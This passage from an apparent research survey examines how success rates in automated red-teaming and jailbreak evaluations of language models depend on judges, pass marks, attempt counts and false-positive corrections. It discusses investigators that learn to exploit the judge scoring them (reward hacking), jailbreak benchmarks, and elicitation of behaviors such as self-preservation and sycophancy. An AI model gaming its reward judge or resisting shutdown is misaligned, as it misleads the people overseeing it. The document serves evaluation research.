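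An investigator does not fully control what the judge reads, because the target writes the response. But many judges also read the investigator's prompt, which could contain text that influences the score. Showing the judge only the response would prevent this, though some behaviors, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, are hard to recognize without the prompt.

Human review of a random sample of wins would give an estimate of the error rate, which the bank's selected set could not. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen wins and finds no false ones, the true share of false wins is below 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The sample should include wins from both early and late in training, since some forms of hacking appear only after hundreds of steps.

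Software can help auditors decide which training steps to inspect. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares responses from different stages of training and looks for features that become more common. Its best version located the start of hacking to within an average of 20 steps across the six runs, without access to the unbiased scores. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. All six runs contained hacking from a single planted bias, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could separate several biases.

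Changing the training algorithm can also reduce hacking without improving the judge. Ackermann and colleagues penalize large gradients, which steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model causes a large change in reward. In their experiment with the 1-to-5 judge, this raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9 to 67.8 percent. The more common penalty for drifting from the original model raised it to 55.5 percent. A similar drift penalty did not prevent hacking of the non-reasoning judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty could steer training toward wrong responses if a judge consistently gives high scores to a broad class of them, because small changes to the model would then barely affect the reward.

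## Re-scoring: how the format changes the reported success rate

Even if a judge scores every transcript correctly, the researcher still has to decide which scores count as a success. We can see how much this decision matters by applying different rules to the same scores.

### Two investigators and a movable pass mark

Suppose two investigators each produce 100 transcripts, which a judge scores from 1 to 10. Investigator A gets 60 scores of 6, 30 of 7 and 10 of 9. Investigator B gets 70 scores of 2 and 30 of 10.

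| Counting rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Share scoring 7 or above | 40% | 30% |
| Share scoring 8 or above | 10% | 30% |
| Share scoring 10 | 0% | 30% |
| Share scoring 7 or above, if the judge adds one point | 100% | 30% |

Agent A has the higher mean score and the higher success rate at a pass mark of 7, but agent B has the higher success rate at 8 because 30 of A's transcripts scored exactly 7. A nearly always elicits a moderate form of the behavior, and B elicits the full behavior in three attempts out of ten.

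If the judge inflates every score by one point, A's success rate rises from 40 to 100 percent, but its mean only to 7.6. B's rate stays at 30 percent because none of its scores are just below the pass mark. A success rate alone doesn't show how many scores are that close, so a reader can't tell whether slight inflation would matter.

Published pass marks vary widely. Bloom's is 7 out of 10, Transluce's September 2025 project required a perfect score, and the Commonwealth Bank's attacker needed a compliance score below 0.25. The exact wording also changes the success rate, which for A is 40 percent with "7 or above" but 10 percent with "above 7".

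This ambiguity may have affected a published result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One of their judges, Qwen3-30B, gave scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, and a score above 0.5 was supposed to count as a success. For one method and target, they report three successes and a mean of 0.035, so the 50 scores total 1.75. But three scores above 0.5 would total at least 1.875. The numbers would fit if a score of exactly 0.5 had also counted. They note that their score-processing code still needs checking.

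The choice between a mean and a success rate doesn't always matter. In the same study, the mean score and the success rate differ by at most about 5 percentage points across the 27 combinations of method and target (including the unmodified requests). This suggests that nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. The judge's instructions encourage this, since a refusal scores 0 and the judge should choose the higher rating when unsure. With scores like these, moving the pass mark would have little effect on the success rate.

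Changing the judge had a much larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues also used keyword matching, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. One attack method succeeded 96.0 percent of the time under this rule, the highest rate of the eight methods, but only 2.7 percent of the time when Qwen3-30B was the judge, the lowest rate. The researchers read 50 of this method's responses from one target and found that 31 merely restated the request. It is unclear whether every judge scored the same responses, so this was not a perfectly controlled re-scoring. But differences in which responses were scored are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap, because the two rules measure different things.

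### What Bloom's elicitation rate leaves out

Bloom uses prompted models as its investigator instead of training one. One agent invents scenarios that might elicit a behavior, another plays the user in a conversation with the target, and a judge scores the conversation. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

Gupta and colleagues used this rate to compare 16 models on four behaviors, including delusional sycophancy and self-preservation. For each model and behavior, they generated three sets of 100 conversations and reported the standard deviation between sets, which measures how much the rate varies when Bloom generates new conversations. They did not report how the rate changes with other pass marks, such as 6 or 8.

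Because they often use thresholds, they cared more about the judge's accuracy at both ends of the scale than about its overall agreement with human scores. But their check against human labels grouped all scores from 7 to 10 together, so it can't show whether 8 would have been a better threshold than 7.

The elicitation rate can leave out how the scores are distributed. In another Bloom experiment, researchers instructed a model to be unduly optimistic in certain contexts. According to an automated summary, 60 percent of the model's conversations scored from 1 to 3 and 24 percent from 7 to 9. The remaining 16 percent presumably scored from 4 to 6. If so, the elicitation rate would be 24 percent at a pass mark of 7 and 40 percent at a pass mark of 4.

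The mean score reflects differences among failed conversations, which the elicitation rate ignores. Suppose two models have an elicitation rate of 24 percent, and their successes average 8. If the first model's other conversations all score 1, its mean is about 2.7. If the second model's all score 6, its mean is about 6.5. A developer would probably want to know that the second model's failures are so close to the pass mark, since a small change in its training could make the behavior far more common.

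Bloom can also report the mean, and Gupta and colleagues give both measures in an experiment that varied which model played the user. One test compared an ordinary model with one instructed to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The two models' mean scores differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points for the other user models. A poor result can therefore reflect either a weak investigator or a well-behaved target.

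### The average attempt and the best attempt

For their misconception rubrics, Li and colleagues report both the success rate within 25 attempts and the mean log verdict probability. The last column of the table shows the mean converted back to a typical probability.

| Investigator | Success within 25 attempts | Mean log verdict probability | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 81.7% | −3.047 | 4.8% |
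| Round 1 of preference training | 83.7% | −2.685 | 6.8% |
| Round 2 | 84.9% | −2.584 | 7.5% |
| Round 3 | 84.4% | −2.568 | 7.7% |
| Full method | 85.2% | −2.612 | 7.3% |

Both measures improved between supervised training and the full method. The Round 3 investigator has the highest mean, but the full method has the highest success rate within 25 attempts.

The full method's design helps explain this. It mixes the investigators from the three rounds, each of which learned to avoid the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds had found. Its mean is the average of the three rounds' means, so it can't exceed the highest of them. But if each round succeeds on different rubrics, a mixture of their prompts can succeed on more rubrics than any single round. The full method leads round 2 by only 0.3 percentage points, though, which could easily be chance. On the rubrics about psychological disorders,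 it did slightly worse than round 3 on both measures.

The two measures can rank the same investigators differently. Suppose one investigator makes 25 attempts at a behavior, and the judge gives each a 20 percent verdict probability. A second investigator gets 1 percent on 24 attempts and 99 percent on one. The first has a much higher mean log probability (−1.61 versus −4.42). But if success requires a probability above 50 percent, only the second investigator succeeds.

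The mean also doesn't show whether successes are spread across many behaviors or concentrated in a few. An investigator that succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts at every behavior will almost certainly elicit each one within 25 attempts. One that succeeds 40 percent of the time on half of the behaviors and never on the others has the same mean, but it will elicit only half of the behaviors.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed this effect when they sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at various sampling settings. At most settings, about 20 percent of individual responses counted as successes, but settings with more randomness produced at least one success on many more requests. With more randomness, some requests that had often worked did so less often, while others that had almost never worked gained a small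 chance of success, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

The number of attempts can matter more than the training method. When Li and colleagues combined the attempts from all three rounds, for a total of 75 per rubric, the success rate on misconceptions rose to 93 percent. This is an increase of about 8 points over the full method with 25 attempts, while all the preference training had added only 3.5 points to the supervised investigator's result. (The extra attempts also gave every round a full set of 25 tries, so the increase may not come from their number alone.)

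Comparisons between methods therefore need the same number of attempts for each method. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for an older one. The newer method's rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older method's was based on a single response. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1 percent chance of success per attempt gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

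It is also useful to test unmodified requests with as many attempts as the attack gets. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 such requests to Llama 2. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, none succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded with 100 responses each. An attack that reached 50 percent with 100 attempts would therefore have done no better than the unmodified requests.

### How false successes add up

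More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of failed responses that the judge marks as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* failed attempts is

$$1 - (1-f)^K$$

| False-positive rate | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 12% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
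| 2% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |

Suppose an investigator really elicits 60 percent of its target behaviors within 25 attempts. With a 2 percent false-positive rate, the judge would wrongly report a success for about 40 percent of the rest. This adds about 16 percentage points, for a reported success rate of 76 percent. (This assumes that the judge recognizes at least one success for each behavior the investigator elicited.)

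Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the table is closer to a worst case for a given average false-positive rate. A judge might misapply one rubric and pass most of the responses scored against it, but make almost no mistakes on the others. In the extreme case, all the errors would fall on 2 percent of the behaviors, and only those would count as false successes.

However, training can make responses that a judge wrongly counts as successes more common, so a false-positive rate measured before training could be much too low afterward.

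Confirming each apparent success with a second judge would help a great deal if the two judges made independent mistakes. If each had a 2 percent false-positive rate, a failed response would pass both only 0.04 percent of the time, and the chance of a false success in 25 attempts would fall from 40 to about 1 percent. But the audits found that different judges can make the same mistake, and a second judge will also reject some real successes. Human review is safer, and it requires reading only the apparent successes.

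### Correcting a success rate for known errors

If a researcher knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, a simple formula can correct the reported rate. Let *p* be the true success rate and let sensitivity be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes. The observed rate is then

$$\text{observed} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

and solving for *p* gives

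$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent marks 22 percent of an investigator's attempts as successes, the corrected rate is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 20 percent.

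The correction is small in this case, but it can be large when successes are rare. If the true success rate were 2 percent, the same judge would report 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate. This judge overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it, so it would make a weak investigator look better than it is and a strong one look worse.

The researcher also has to estimate the error rates from a sample of human-labeled responses. In the example above, suppose the 22 percent came from 1,000 attempts, and the error rates came from 100 real successes and 100 real failures. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 25 percent for the true rate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-positive rate, so judging more attempts would barely narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the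 human labels between the two groups, which here works out to about 2.5 failures for every success.

The correction works poorly if the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures, because it then divides by a number close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* tested it on comparisons between models and found that its confidence intervals were often too wide to be useful. The 2026 paper also tested three alternatives that combine human and judge labels more efficiently. Their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but were still 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average.

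Lee and colleagues show that the basic correction remains valid if the labeled sample and the test data have different success rates. This is useful in elicitation because a researcher can include extra successes in the sample when successes are rare. But the judge's false positive and false negative rates must each be the same in the sample as in the test data, and this may not be true when comparing two investigators.

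Suppose investigator C trained against the judge and investigator D did not. The judge's sensitivity is 90 percent for both, but its false-positive rate is 15 percent on C's transcripts and 5 percent on D's.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 25% |
| Observed rate | 30% | 26% |
| Corrected with D's error rates | 29% | 25% |
| Corrected with each investigator's own error rates | 20% | 25% |

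The observed rates wrongly put investigator C ahead of D by 3.75 percentage points. Correcting both rates with D's error rates widens this lead slightly, to about 4.4 points. Only using separate error rates for C and D restores the correct order.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this reversal in a comparison of two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, a judge's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by 38 percentage points for one model's answers but only 9 points for the other's. Because of differences like this, a correction that used the same error rates for both models favored the wrong one with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on a corrected comparison.

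A comparison between two targets can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80 percent accurate on two targets that each have a true success rate of 50 percent, but it reports 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. It must therefore miss more real successes on the first target and count more failures as successes on the second.

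When a result counts any success within several attempts, the correction has to use error rates for the whole set of attempts. In the earlier example with a reported rate of 76 percent, the false-positive rate for a set of 25 was about 40 percent. If the judge recognizes every set that contains a real success, the corrected rate is (0.76 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 60 percent. Using the 2 percent false-positive rate for single attempts would give about 76 percent, leaving nearly all of the error in place.

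### What a report needs to state

Readers can compare two elicitation results only if they know how each researcher counted successes. This table shows what a report on investigator A might include. Everything in it except the scores is invented.

| What to state | Example for investigator A |
|---|---|
| Scale | Whole numbers from 1 to 10, with the rubric in full |
| Pass mark | 7 or above |
| Attempts per behavior | 20 behaviors, five attempts each, with no attempts left out |
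| Judge | The model's name and version, its instructions and its sampling settings |
| Source of the training reward | A different judge |
| Score distribution | 60 scores of 6, 30 of 7 and 10 of 9 |

The score distribution is the most useful addition to a success rate, because readers can use it to calculate the mean and the rate at any pass mark. In this example, it fits on one line. A reader who sees only "40 percent" cannot know that a pass mark of 8 would reduce the rate to 10 percent.

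A score distribution pooled across behaviors still isn't enough to calculate the success rate within several attempts. At a pass mark of 7, A's 40 successes could all come from 8 behaviors, or they could include at least one from each of the 20, so its success rate within five attempts could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. Reporting the scores separately for each behavior would resolve this.

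Readers also need to know whether the judge supplied the training reward, since the investigator may have learned to exploit that judge. If the researcher has no other judge, the report should include human labels for a random sample of transcripts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

Reports should also explain which attempts they exclude. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's elicitation rate for one behavior rose slightly after they removed conversations that seemed unrealistic, invalid or recognizable as tests. Removing these conversations may well improve the measurement, but the resulting rate isn't comparable with one that includes every conversation.

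A prompted investigator's results depend on its settings. In Bloom's tests of whether models favor themselves, changing how much the investigator reasoned altered the ranking of the target models more than changing the conversation length or the number of examples did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to cite Bloom results with the configuration file used to produce them.

Stored scores are enough to test a new pass mark, but testing a new judge requires the transcripts. Developers may have good reasons not to publish transcripts of harmful behavior. They could still publish the scores for each attempt and give outside evaluators access to the transcripts.
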